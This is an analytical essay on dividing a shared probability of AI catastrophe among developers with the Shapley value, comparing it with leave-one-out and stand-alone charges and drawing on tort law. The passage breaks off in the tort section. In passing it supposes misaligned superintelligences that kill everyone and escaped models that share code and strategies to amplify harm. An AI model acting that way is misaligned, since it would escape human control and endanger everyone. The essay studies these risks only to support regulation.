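# Dividing a shared catastrophic AI risk among developers with the Shapley value

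## How the Shapley value divides a risk that several developers produce

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the parties who jointly produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might split the gains. The same arithmetic works equally well for costs and risks. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) uses it to divide the risk of a banking crisis among banks.

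Advanced AI poses a similar problem. Several companies are building powerful systems, and a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over an AI system, could come from any of them or from some combination. A government might cap the danger with a risk budget, a limit on the total probability of catastrophe that all developers together may impose over a stated period. To apply the budget to individual companies, it needs a rule for how much of the total to count against each, and no single rule is obviously right. For example, if two companies sell models that would serve the same attacker equally well, each can truthfully say that the attacker would otherwise have used the other's model, even though either model would have been enough for the attack by itself.

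### Three charges for one risk

Let N be the set of all developers and S any subset of them. Game theorists call S a coalition and N the grand coalition, although the members need not have agreed on anything. The coalition risk function, v(S), gives the probability of catastrophe if only the developers in S were active.

The one formal condition is that v must be zero for the empty set. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021), which applies the Shapley value to the risk of a financial portfolio, requires nothing more. For AI, this means that v counts only the danger that developers add to whatever would exist without them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes quantitative limits that would apply across companies, similarly separates baseline harm from the additional harm that AI enables.

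In a hypothetical case with two developers, A alone would create a 2% probability of catastrophe, B alone 4%, and both together 5%. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, two end in catastrophe if only A is active, four if only B is, and five if both are. One future must therefore be on both A's list and B's, and all the difficulty in dividing the risk comes from that shared future. Independent risks of 2% and 4% would combine to 5.92%, so this example assumes the two dangers overlap much more than chance would produce.

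A developer's stand-alone charge is the risk it would pose if it were the only developer. This is 2% for A and 4% for B, which add up to more than the total risk of 5% because the shared future is counted twice. A developer's leave-one-out charge is the total risk minus the risk that would remain without that developer. This is 5% − 4% = 1% for A and 5% − 2% = 3% for B, which add up to only 4% because neither developer is charged for the shared future. The leave-one-out charge is close to what AI policy debates call marginal risk. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post hostile to the idea, describes it as how much worse one more builder makes things when others are already building. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists a competitor's model among the possible baselines for it.

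The Shapley share uses both kinds of comparison. It averages a developer's marginal contribution, the change in risk when that developer joins, over every order in which the developers could be added to a world with none. If A comes first, A adds 2 percentage points and B adds 3. If B comes first, B adds 4 and A adds 1. The contributions total 5 points in each order. Averaging the two orders gives A a share of 1.5 points and B a share of 3.5, so the developers split the shared future equally.

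| Charge | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Leave-one-out | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Shapley share | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5% |

The sums matter to anyone running a risk budget. Suppose the ceiling is 4.5%. A regulator who added up leave-one-out charges would get 4% and conclude that the industry was within its limit, when the true total was 5%. With a ceiling of 5.5%, stand-alone charges would produce the opposite mistake. (What a company's share implies about the risk it may be permitted to create is a further question, since a share only divides a total that already exists.)

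The errors reverse when developers are complements, meaning that their joint risk exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Suppose A and B are each harmless alone but create a 5% risk together, perhaps because one supplies a capability and the other the means to misuse it. Their stand-alone charges add up to zero. Their leave-one-out charges are 5% each and add up to 10%, because removing either developer removes the whole risk. The Shapley shares are 2.5% each.

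In both examples, each developer's presence changes the other's share by the same amount. In the first, B's presence lowers A's share from 2% to 1.5%, and A's presence lowers B's share from 4% to 3.5%. Tarashev and colleagues point out that this equality holds for any two institutions, and they regard it as the intuitive sense in which the rule is fair.

### The general formula

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the definition in its most intuitive form. Arrange the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely. A player's value is the average amount by which it raises v when it joins the players ahead of it. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides, write the same average as a sum over coalitions. For n developers, the share of developer i is

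$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where |S| is the number of developers in S. The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to the coalition S. The fraction in front of it is the probability that the developers in S, and nobody else, come before i in a random order. There are n! possible orders. In the ones that count, the members of S take the first |S| places, which they can do in |S|! ways; i comes next; and the remaining n − |S| − 1 developers follow in any order, which gives (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Multiply the two counts, divide by n!, and the result is the weight.

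With three developers, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one other developer, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. Each coalition size gets a total weight of 1/3 because developer i is equally likely to come first, second or third. The number of terms in the sum doubles with each developer added.

In one of Shapley's examples, two people each own a right glove and a third owns a left glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. Each right-glove owner adds a dollar only if the left-glove owner has already joined and the other right-glove owner has not. That coalition has a weight of 1/6, so each right-glove owner gets about 17 cents. The left-glove owner adds a dollar unless he joins first, so he gets about 67 cents. Shapley compared this with a competitive market, where the price of right gloves would fall to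 zero because there are too many of them.

The glove example applies directly to risk if the dollar becomes a 1% probability of a catastrophe that needs two ingredients, one that only developer C supplies and one that either A or B could supply. The Shapley value assigns 0.67% to C and 0.17% each to A and B. The leave-one-out method assigns the full 1% to C, which happens to give the right total here but leaves A and B with no share of the risk.

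For Shapley, v(S) was the amount a coalition could be sure of winning whatever the other players did, whereas a coalition risk function assumes that the other developers are absent. The formula works with either definition because it needs only a number for each coalition. But it doesn't supply those numbers, so someone has to estimate them for hypothetical worlds in which some developers are absent.

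### Four axioms and one rule

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable convention among many. The case for it is a theorem: four conditions, each of which seems modest, leave no other rule standing. Stated for developers, they are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up exactly to the total risk, v(N). (The name fits the division of winnings, where a split that hands out the whole total is efficient in the economist's sense: no player could get more without another getting less. For a risk, the axiom requires only that the charges add up, and it does not tell anyone whether the total is worth running.)
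- Symmetry: two developers with the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a developer that changes the risk of no coalition at all gets a share of zero.
- Additivity: if one risk function is the sum of two others, each developer's share of it is the sum of its shares of the two.

Shapley proved in 1953 that his value is the only rule that meets all of these axioms. Some statements of the theorem list three axioms, because Shapley originally included the null player axiom in the efficiency axiom. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the efficiency axiom covers any group T whose members alone determine the risk of every coalition, and requires the shares within T to add up to v(T). If developer i is a null player, then everyone except i forms such a group. Their shares add up to the total risk, so i's share is zero.

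Shapley's proof uses the fact that any v is a sum of simple pieces. Each piece belongs to one group R and assigns a fixed number to every coalition that contains all of R, and zero to every other coalition. In the example, v is 2 for A, 4 for B and 5 for both together. It is the sum of three pieces: 2 for the group containing only A, 4 for the group containing only B, and −1 for the group containing both. The last piece subtracts the shared future, which the first two both count.

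The axioms determine how each piece is divided. Developers outside R are null players and get zero. Developers inside R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to the number attached to the piece. So A gets 2 from the first piece, B gets 4 from the second, and each gets −0.5 from the third. By additivity, A's total must be 1.5 and B's 3.5. The same steps work for any number of developers and any v, so at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. Averaging over orders satisfies them, so it is that rule.

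This argument applies the axioms to every possible risk function, including pieces with negative values, although a regulator has only one real function to divide. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to accept the axioms for that function, its restrictions to smaller groups of players, and the sums and differences of these.

The stand-alone and leave-one-out charges satisfy symmetry, the null-player condition and additivity, but fail efficiency. In the first example, the stand-alone charges add up to less than the total risk and the leave-one-out charges add up to more. Other rules fail only one of the other axioms. An equal split of 2.5% each fails only the null-player condition, since it would charge a developer that added no risk. Charging by date of entry, so that A is charged 2% for entering first and B is charged the 3% it then added, fails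 only symmetry. A developer's Shapley share is the average of its entry-date charges over all possible orders of entry.

The remaining condition is additivity, which leave-one-out charges violate if a regulator scales them up to sum to the total risk. In the example, this scaling raises A's charge from 1% to 1.25% and B's from 3% to 3.75%. Suppose that example describes a biological hazard, and that there is also a cyber hazard with a risk of 3% from A alone, 1% from B alone and 3% from both. The scaled charges for the cyber hazard are 3% for A and zero for B, so A's charges for the two hazards total 4.25%. But if the regulator adds the hazards before scaling (5% from either developer alone, 8% from both), A's charge is 4%. The Shapley shares are 4% each either way.

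(Probabilities add like this only when the two catastrophes cannot both happen. Expected harm always adds, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends expected harm as the basic quantity for misuse thresholds.)

Tarashev and colleagues give a second practical reason to want this property. Nobody knows which model of a crisis is right, so a supervisor may want to give weight to several models. Because the Shapley value is linear, the shares computed from a weighted mixture of models equal the average of each model's shares, with the same weights. This reason also applies to catastrophic AI risk, where estimates differ at least as much as they do for banking risk.

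Additivity looks more like a bookkeeping convenience than a principle of fairness, and someone could reject it without obvious error. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), a working paper whose journal version followed in 1985, showed that the Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency if additivity is replaced with a condition called strong monotonicity. This condition requires that if a game changes so that a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the player's allocation must not fall. Young's proof needs only the weaker condition that a player's share depends on nothing except its own marginal contributions.

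Young's condition is a natural one for developers to ask for. Suppose B becomes more dangerous, so that it now poses a risk of 8% alone and 9% together with A. A still adds 2 points when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its Shapley share stays at 1.5%. Under stand-alone charges scaled to fit the total, A's charge would rise from 1.67% to 1.8% because B became more dangerous. A company could reasonably complain about that, and I think Young's condition is a better argument for the Shapley value than the one Shapley gave.

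### Proposals for AI developers

No one appears to have published a scheme that charges AI developers their Shapley shares of a catastrophic risk. Searches of preprints up to late 2026 found none, though they could have missed a proposal in a law journal or on a forum.

The closest calculation is in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three labs racing as AI comes to automate AI research. In the main scenario, which Gan presents as an illustration rather than an estimate, the race carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, compared with 4.1% if one common rule set every lab's research spending. The gap arises because the labs compete for a commercial prize and each lab bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds.

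How much of the gap each force explains depends on which one the calculation removes first. In a milder scenario, where development at full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. The average over both orders is 44%, which implies that removing the contest second closes only 19%. Averaging over both orders is the Shapley calculation for two players, but the players here are the forces rather than the labs, so no lab is assigned a share of the risk.

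*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a shared risk without dividing it. Two firms face a common disaster whose likelihood depends on how far the more capable firm is past a safety threshold. This model could supply a coalition risk function. At any given moment, the less capable firm adds nothing to the hazard, so its leave-one-out charge is zero. But if it is also past the threshold, it would create some hazard alone, and its Shapley share is half of that hazard.

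Researchers have already applied the Shapley value to other questions about AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the added risk of cyberattacks among the factors in a risk model, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides an extreme event among the actions of simulated agents. *AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan, 2026), an announcement of a paper on taxing AI firms, does consider companies, but it uses the Shapley value to separate what developers contribute to their models from what others or the public contribute, and so measures what the firms deserve to earn.

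*CENTRY* (2026) sets a risk budget for a single AI system and splits it among the system's datasets, hardware and models. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI as a group, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making each frontier company pay part of the cost of its rivals' catastrophic failures, to give companies a reason to monitor one another.

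## Three interchangeable developers, any of which could cause the catastrophe

A sharing rule is easiest to examine when the developers are all alike. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, a post by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger in his newsletter *The Real AI*, gives a small numerical model of that case. The commenter supposes that three companies are trying to build a superintelligence, here an AI system capable enough to kill everyone. Each company has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, but only a 10% chance of having aligned its system by then, meaning that the system would not kill everyone. The three are equally likely to get there first, and the first system determines the outcome, because an aligned superintelligence would prevent misaligned ones from arising later.

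Since only the first system counts, the probability of catastrophe is 90% of the probability that at least one company succeeds. With s companies active,

$$v(s)=0.9\,(1-0.2^{s})$$

One company alone has an 80% chance of success, which gives a risk of 72%. With two companies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96% and the risk is 86.4%. With three, the chance is 99.2% and the risk is 89.28%, so the third company adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk. As the commenter put it, most of the marginal risk came from going from no developers to one.

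The leave-one-out charge is 2.88 percentage points for each company, and the three charges sum to 8.64, less than a tenth of the real total of 89.28. The stand-alone charge is 72 points each, and the three sum to 216, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%. The Shapley share is the average of what a company adds by joining first, second or third, with each position equally likely. Those additions are 72, 14.4 and 2.88 points, so each company's share is 29.76 and the three shares sum to 89.28.

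Sorting the catastrophes by how many of the three companies would have succeeded shows where these sums come from.

| Companies that would succeed | Probability of catastrophe | Sum of leave-one-out charges | Sum of stand-alone charges | Sum of Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.64% | 8.64% | 8.64% | 8.64% |
| Two | 34.56% | 0% | 69.12% | 34.56% |
| Three | 46.08% | 0% | 138.24% | 46.08% |
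| Total | 89.28% | 8.64% | 216% | 89.28% |

As in the two-developer example, the leave-one-out method omits futures in which more than one company succeeds, and the stand-alone method counts them more than once. Leave-one-out charges therefore cover only the futures in which exactly one company succeeds, which are rare in this model.

### What "3-10 times lower" measures

The commenter was trying to correct an estimate in Krueger's post. Krueger counted three to ten frontier AI developers and reasoned that, naively, the marginal risk from one of them should be 3-10 times lower than the total. He doubted that a reduction of this size could make an unacceptable risk of human extinction acceptable.

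When developers are interchangeable, each one's Shapley share is the total risk divided by the number of developers. In the commenter's model, that is 89.28% ÷ 3 = 29.76%, the figure above. But Krueger was writing about marginal risk, which corresponds to the leave-one-out charge, so the commenter was right about the quantity Krueger named. Krueger's arithmetic was correct for the Shapley share, which he did not mention. With three companies, the leave-one-out charge is 31 times lower than the total. With ten companies in the same model, the total would be almost 90% and each Shapley share 9%, while the leave-one-out charge would be about 0.00004%, more than two million times lower than the total.

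An extra 2.88 points of extinction risk is still a lot, so Krueger's conclusion holds after the correction when there are three companies, but not when there are ten, at least if marginal risk is the right way to judge a company. Someone who still thinks the tenth company is acting unacceptably needs another measure to support that view.

Krueger accepted the correction and added a footnote giving two reasons his estimate was too high. The first is overdetermination. If two AI systems go rogue and either would have killed everyone by itself, the other made no difference. The second is correlation. The companies use similar technology, so if one system turns out to be unsafe, the rest probably will too.

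The effect of correlation depends on what the companies have in common. In the commenter's model, it makes no difference whether their alignment efforts succeed or fail together, because only one system's alignment matters. But if all three companies face the same obstacle to building a superintelligence, so that either all of them succeed or none does, the risk is 72% with one, two or three companies. The leave-one-out charge then drops to zero and each company's Shapley share to 24 percentage points.

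The leave-one-out charge also depends on the assumption that the first system determines the outcome. Suppose an aligned superintelligence offers no protection and any misaligned one is fatal. If the companies' alignment efforts are independent, the risk is 72% with one company, 92.16% with two and 97.8% with three. The leave-one-out charge nearly doubles, from 2.88 to 5.64 points, while the Shapley share rises from 29.76 to 32.6 points. If the alignment efforts succeed or fail together, the commenter's original figures return. An outsider would struggle to tell which assumptions are closest to the truth, so a charge that doubles or vanishes depending on them is hard to rely on.

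### Small risks

The naive calculation is more accurate when the risk is smaller, as Krueger noted in his reply. In GovAI's example, one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and two such models could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the exact total is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. The stand-alone charge is then 1% for each model, the leave-one-out charge is 0.99%, and the Shapley share is 0.995%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

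The gap is small because the futures in which both models would have caused the event have a probability of only 0.01%. For n developers with independent risks of p each, the leave-one-out charge is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the stand-alone charge multiplied by (1 − p) once for every rival. With ten developers at 1% each, the total risk is 9.56% and the gap is still small, with a leave-one-out charge of 0.91%, a Shapley share of 0.96% and a stand-alone charge of 1%. At 72% each, two rivals are enough to cut the leave-one-out charge to less than a twelfth of the stand-alone charge.

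Small risks give similar stand-alone charges, leave-one-out charges and Shapley shares only if they are also close to independent. If the two models share a flaw that makes them either both fail or both not fail, the total risk is 1%, the leave-one-out charges are zero and the Shapley shares are 0.5% each. GovAI worries more that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, which would make them complements. If that raised the total to 3%, each model's leave-one-out charge would be 2%, twice its stand-alone charge, and its Shapley share would be 1.5%.

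### Perfect substitutes

The rules disagree most when any one developer is enough to create the whole risk T and the others add nothing to it. Then v(S) = T for every coalition S with at least one member. Each developer's stand-alone charge is T, and with two or more developers, each one's leave-one-out charge is zero. In any order of arrival, the first developer adds T and the rest add nothing. Each of n developers comes first in 1/n of the orders, so each has a Shapley share of T/n.

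People most often assume this pattern in cases of misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model, so a company may conclude that weakening its own safeguards makes no difference once a rival's model is available. According to GovAI, this is true only if the attacker knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains no extra advantage from using both models together. GovAI rates the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely.

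The case stops being pure once the attacker might not know of every model. Suppose the attacker knows of each model with an independent probability of 80%, and one known model is enough. With s models available, the risk is then T(1 − 0.2ˢ), the same formula as in the commenter's model with T in place of 90%. With three models, removing one lowers the risk by only 3.2% of T, so each company can still say that its model makes almost no difference.

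A company's thresholds can also produce a zero charge for every substitute. Meta's safety framework of February 2025, as GovAI describes it, places a model above the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without it. Two equally dangerous models would each stay below the threshold because the other exists, though GovAI notes that it is unclear how Meta applies the criterion in practice. The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of frontier safety policies, reports that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the commenter's model, the third company's system would score 72 points against a world without AI and 2.88 points against a world that already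 has its rivals' systems.

A perfect substitute is redundant, but it is not a null player, because it adds the full risk T when it joins the empty coalition. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds a measure of responsibility on the Shapley value and relies on the null-player property to guarantee that agents who contribute nothing to an outcome get no responsibility for it. That property would give zero to a company that makes spreadsheets, but not to one whose model could have armed the terrorist.

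GovAI's brief also gives a case in which both of the simpler charges are zero. A worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. The worker is certain to fall ill, but every leave-one-out charge is zero because removing one mine leaves four, and every stand-alone charge is zero because one mine alone would not have caused the disease. In any order of the five mines, the second makes the exposure sufficient to cause the disease. Each mine comes second in a fifth of the orders, so each gets a Shapley share of one fifth.

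The commenter's three companies, the perfect substitutes and the five mines all end with an equal division, and no one needs the intermediate risks to work it out. If a player is equally likely to take each position in the order, its average contribution is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\bigl[v(s)-v(s-1)\bigr]=\frac{v(n)}{n}$$

because every v(s) between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Symmetry and efficiency alone give the same answer. This is a real advantage for a regulator. The leave-one-out and stand-alone charges both depend on worlds that do not exist. For interchangeable developers, the Shapley share depends only on the risk in the actual world, which is hard enough to estimate.

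Some of the difficulty remains, because calling two developers interchangeable under the symmetry axiom is also a claim about hypothetical worlds. An inspector might accept that claim for three companies with similar models, safeguards and access to computing power. Once one company's model is plainly more dangerous than the others, the equal split is no longer justified and the intermediate risks are needed again.

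### Entry, splits and mergers

Each company's share is T/n, so it falls as n grows. In the commenter's model, a single company bears 72 points, two companies bear 43.2 each, and three bear 29.76 each. The first company's share falls even though its system hasn't changed and the total risk rises with each new entrant.

The third company raises the total risk by 2.88 points but bears a share of 29.76. Its two rivals' shares each fall by 13.44 points, which accounts for the other 26.88. A company required to pay in proportion to its share would therefore have a financial reason to welcome new competitors.

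The fall from 72 to 29.76 does not show that the original company became less to blame. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), which defines a player's responsibility as its Shapley value, warns that this value measures each player against the others within a given game and is not intended for comparison across models. The share of 29.76 among three developers and the share of 43.2 among two come from different games.

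Suppose a regulator caps each developer's Shapley share at 1%, and three perfect substitutes create a total risk of 3%. Each has a share of 1% and passes. If only one of them existed, it would create the same 3% risk and fail. When the developers' risks overlap only partly, a new entrant can even raise the total risk while bringing everyone under the cap. In the commenter's model with an absurdly lax cap of 30%, one company fails with a share of 72%, and two fail with 43.2% each. A third raises the total risk to 89.28% but lowers each share to 29.76%, so all three pass.

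A cap on leave-one-out charges would be worse, because perfect substitutes would pass it however large T was. A cap on stand-alone charges would catch the substitutes, each of which poses a 3% risk alone, but it would allow ten independent developers at 1% each, whose total risk is 9.56%. A cap on Shapley shares holds the total to a chosen level if the regulator divides that level by the number of developers. For a total of 1%, three identical developers would each get a cap of a third of a percent, and a fourth developer would lower everyone's cap to a quarter of a percent.

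Because the risk is divided by the number of developers, each share depends on what counts as one developer. Two perfect substitutes, A and B, have shares of T/2 each. If A splits into two subsidiaries that can each create the whole risk, all three players have shares of T/3, so A's total share rises to 2T/3. B's share falls from T/2 to T/3, although B has done nothing. Conversely, if two of three substitutes merge, their combined share falls from 2T/3 to T/2, and the remaining company's rises from T/3 to T/2.

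The merger gain doesn't depend on perfect substitution. Suppose two of the commenter's three companies merge and keep both of their projects running, so that the total risk remains 89.28%. The merged company alone would pose a risk of 86.4%, and it would add 17.28 points to its rival's 72. Its share is the average of 86.4 and 17.28, which is 51.84, down from the 59.52 that the two companies had between them before the merger. The outsider's share rises from 29.76 to 37.44. If the merged company closed one project, the outsider's share would rise further, to 43.2, even though the total risk would fall to 86.4%.

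*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) studies the same weakness in payments for data, where the incentive is reversed. If a dataset from A and a dataset from B are valuable only together, each provider earns half the value. If A splits its data between two names and both pieces are still necessary, each of the three identities earns a third, so A collects two-thirds. The paper proves that no payment rule can both satisfy exact Shapley fairness over the submitted identities and prevent gains from splitting in every game where extra data never reduces value.

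If the share were a charge instead of a payment, that split would hurt A. But splitting does not always raise a share. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a player that holds half of the total power. Any whole-number split into two identities raises its total to two-thirds, while a split into five lowers it to one-sixth.

An AI developer could profit by splitting into subsidiaries in a way that recreates Shapley's glove example. Suppose a catastrophe needs two ingredients, one from company A and one from company C, so each has a share of T/2. If A sets up a second subsidiary that offers the same ingredient, C's share rises to 2T/3, and A's two subsidiaries have T/6 each, or T/3 in all. The split cuts A's charge by a third and raises C's by the same amount, without making anyone safer.

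The usual fix is the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. It takes the ownership groups as given and averages only over the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. In the example with two substitutes, where A has split into A1 and A2, this excludes the orders that put B between the two subsidiaries. B comes first in two of the four remaining orders, A1 in one and A2 in one, so B's share is T/2 and each subsidiary's is T/4. A's total is back at T/2. In the example with two ingredients, the same restriction brings A's total back from T/3 to T/2. In general, a group's Owen values add up to the share it would have had if each group were a single player.

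The calculation therefore depends on knowing who owns whom. If a regulator can see that two subsidiaries have the same parent, it can count them as one developer. This is harder when a company funds a nominally independent laboratory, or licenses its model to a partner that sells it under another name.

The Owen value doesn't stop companies from lowering their charges by merging. Two companies that merge become one group, and their combined charge falls to T/2, as it does under the ordinary Shapley value. A regulator could instead treat each project as a player and charge owners for all their projects, so a merger wouldn't change what they owe in total. But companies could then change their charges by dividing or combining projects. A charge that didn't depend on how companies organise themselves would have to be based on a quantity that adds up when they combine, such as computing power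 used, and it would lose the connection to marginal contributions that gave the Shapley value its appeal.

The grouping also doesn't help when three separate companies each meet a 1% cap but together pose a 3% risk, because they have no common owner.

### The replaceability objection

A company that joins two others in the commenter's model could object that its share is 29.76 points, about ten times the 2.88 points by which it raised the risk. A perfect substitute that joined two others would have a share of T/3 even though it did not change the risk at all. If the company shut down and its rivals carried on as before, the risk would fall only by the company's leave-one-out charge, so on this view it should answer only for that amount.

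The complaint is right about a real limit of the shares. A regulator that took them as forecasts would expect closing one company to remove 29.76 points of risk, but it would remove only 2.88. Closing two would remove 17.28 points rather than 59.52. The shares add up to the risk removed only when all three companies close.

However, the objection tends to overlook that exempting every redundant developer breaks efficiency in this case. If no developer is assigned risk that would have existed without it, three perfect substitutes are each assigned zero, and all of T is left unassigned. Assigning risk by order of entry would preserve the total and satisfy the latecomer, with 72 points for the first company, 14.4 for the second and 2.88 for the third. But companies doing the same thing with the same technology would then have very different shares.

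Assigning risk by date of entry also rewards developers for taking smaller steps. Krueger points out that a company can reduce the marginal risk of each step by moving at the same pace in smaller increments. Ten companies that each add 1% in a month together produce a 10% increase. GovAI describes a similar "boiling frog" effect, in which increases that look acceptable one at a time accumulate unnoticed.

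The more basic reply is that the objection confuses what a company should do next, given what everyone else is doing, with how to divide responsibility for a result that several companies produced. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *eas forgot what marginal means*, explains that marginal reasoning, in the sense familiar from charity, takes all the current actors as given to find the most effective next move for a new one. This is a sensible way to choose where to donate, but it was never meant to describe how much of the existing situation each current actor brought about. If all three of the commenter's companies apply it to themselves, each correctly concludes that it matters very little, yet together they create a risk of 89.28%.

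Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 shows how easily the two questions run together. If a competitor crossed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The increase is a leave-one-out quantity, and it answers the question of what would happen if Anthropic changed course. "Attributable" is a word about responsibility. Under a Shapley division, the share attributable to Anthropic in such a case could be half of the total risk or more. (The policy also committed Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic has since rewritten it.)

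Another commenter on Krueger's post denied that anyone justifies work on advanced AI by its small marginal risk, and wrote that people do it because they think their contribution improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that his target was the institutional use of the concept. GovAI's review partly supports him, since at least six companies' frameworks considered marginal risk relative to competitors as of October 2025. But those provisions justify weaker safeguards and don't address whether the company should be building the system at all. A company that lowered the total risk would have a negative marginal contribution, which cannot happen among interchangeable developers in this model.

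Even as advice, the marginal calculation is incomplete when several companies can decide together. Krueger remarks that if a single project is dangerous enough, its builder has no reason to go first, and the situation is then a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. The commenter's numbers fit his description. If each company would accept up to 5 extra points of extinction risk for a chance at the prize, none would start alone, which adds 72 points, or join a single rival, which adds 14.4, but any would join two rivals, which adds 2.88. So by the same marginal reasoning, nobody wants to begin if nobody is building, and nobody wants to stop if all three are. It gives no company grounds to propose that all three stop, which would remove the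 whole 89.28 points.

All of this takes the rivals' conduct as fixed, an assumption that fails when one company's entry makes the others hurry.

Other measures of responsibility give results close to the Shapley value for perfect substitutes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame* bases an agent's degree of responsibility on how much the situation would have to change before the agent's action became critical to the outcome. If k other agents would have to behave differently first, the degree is 1/(k + 1). For each of three substitutes, two rivals would have to drop out, so the degree is one third, the same proportion of T that the Shapley value assigns. For the asbestos mines, three of the other four would have to drop out before any one mine became critical, so each mine has a degree of one quarter, and the five degrees add up to more than one. The measure is therefore unsuitable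 for dividing a fixed total, though it can still show how close each agent was to making the difference.

A deeper disagreement is over whether this kind of responsibility can be divided at all. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, cites the philosopher David Cooper's 1968 argument that collective responsibility is not always divisible among individuals. Someone who takes this view could say that each of the three companies is responsible for the entire 89.28%, and that a share of 29.76 percentage points understates each company's responsibility. That would be reasonable to tell a company's board, but a regulator with a fixed risk budget still has to count the same risk only once.

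Attribution is harder to separate from advice once developers must pay according to their shares. A company that pays in proportion to its 29.76 points will consider the payment when deciding whether to build, whatever the regulator intended. If one of the three leaves because of the payment, the risk falls by 2.88 points and the remaining two developers' shares rise to 43.2 points each.

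## Fires, a pushed car and a bridge: unneeded causes in tort law

Tort law, which makes people pay for harm that they wrongfully cause, has long dealt with redundant causes. In the best-known example, two careless campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so each camper can truthfully say that the lodge would have burned anyway. Legal scholars have written about such cases since at least the 1930s. In many of their examples, the actors contribute unequally, unlike the three identical companies in the commenter's model.

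Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, model the standard examples as cooperative games. The players are the wrongdoers, and v(S) is the damage that would have occurred if only the members of S had acted wrongfully. In these examples, v(S) is either the full damage d or zero. Only v(N), where N is the set of all the wrongdoers, is the victim's actual loss, and the other values are hypothetical.

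Under the but-for test, the standard legal test of causation, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In the game, this corresponds to the actor's marginal contribution to the grand coalition, or its leave-one-out charge. Each camper's marginal contribution is zero, so neither would be liable. But courts have uniformly held both fire-setters liable, according to the legal scholar Michael Green, whom Ferey and Dehez quote.

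Another legal scholar, Richard Wright, developed an alternative, the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act passes if it belongs to some set of acts that was enough to produce the harm and would not have been enough without it. Each fire was enough by itself, so both campers are causes. In the game, an actor passes if its marginal contribution to at least one coalition is d.

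Both tests use the same list of marginal contributions as the Shapley value. The but-for test uses only the actor's contribution to the grand coalition. An actor passes the NESS test if any contribution on the list is non-zero, but the result is only yes or no, so an actor who was decisive in most combinations counts the same as one who was decisive in a single combination. The Shapley value averages the whole list. As long as an extra wrongdoer never undoes the harm, an actor has a positive Shapley share exactly when it passes the NESS test.

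### Four cases

The two fires are another case of perfect substitutes. Whichever camper joins first adds the whole damage and the other adds nothing, so each has a share of one half.

The next case comes from the Third Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's statement of the principles of American tort law. Able, Baker and Charlie each carelessly lean on Paul's car, which is parked at a mountain lookout, and it rolls over the curb and off the mountain. The force of any two of them would have moved it past the curb, but the force of one would not, so no one person's force was necessary or sufficient. Whatever order the three are added in, the second is decisive. Each is second in a third of the orders, so each one's Shapley share is one third.

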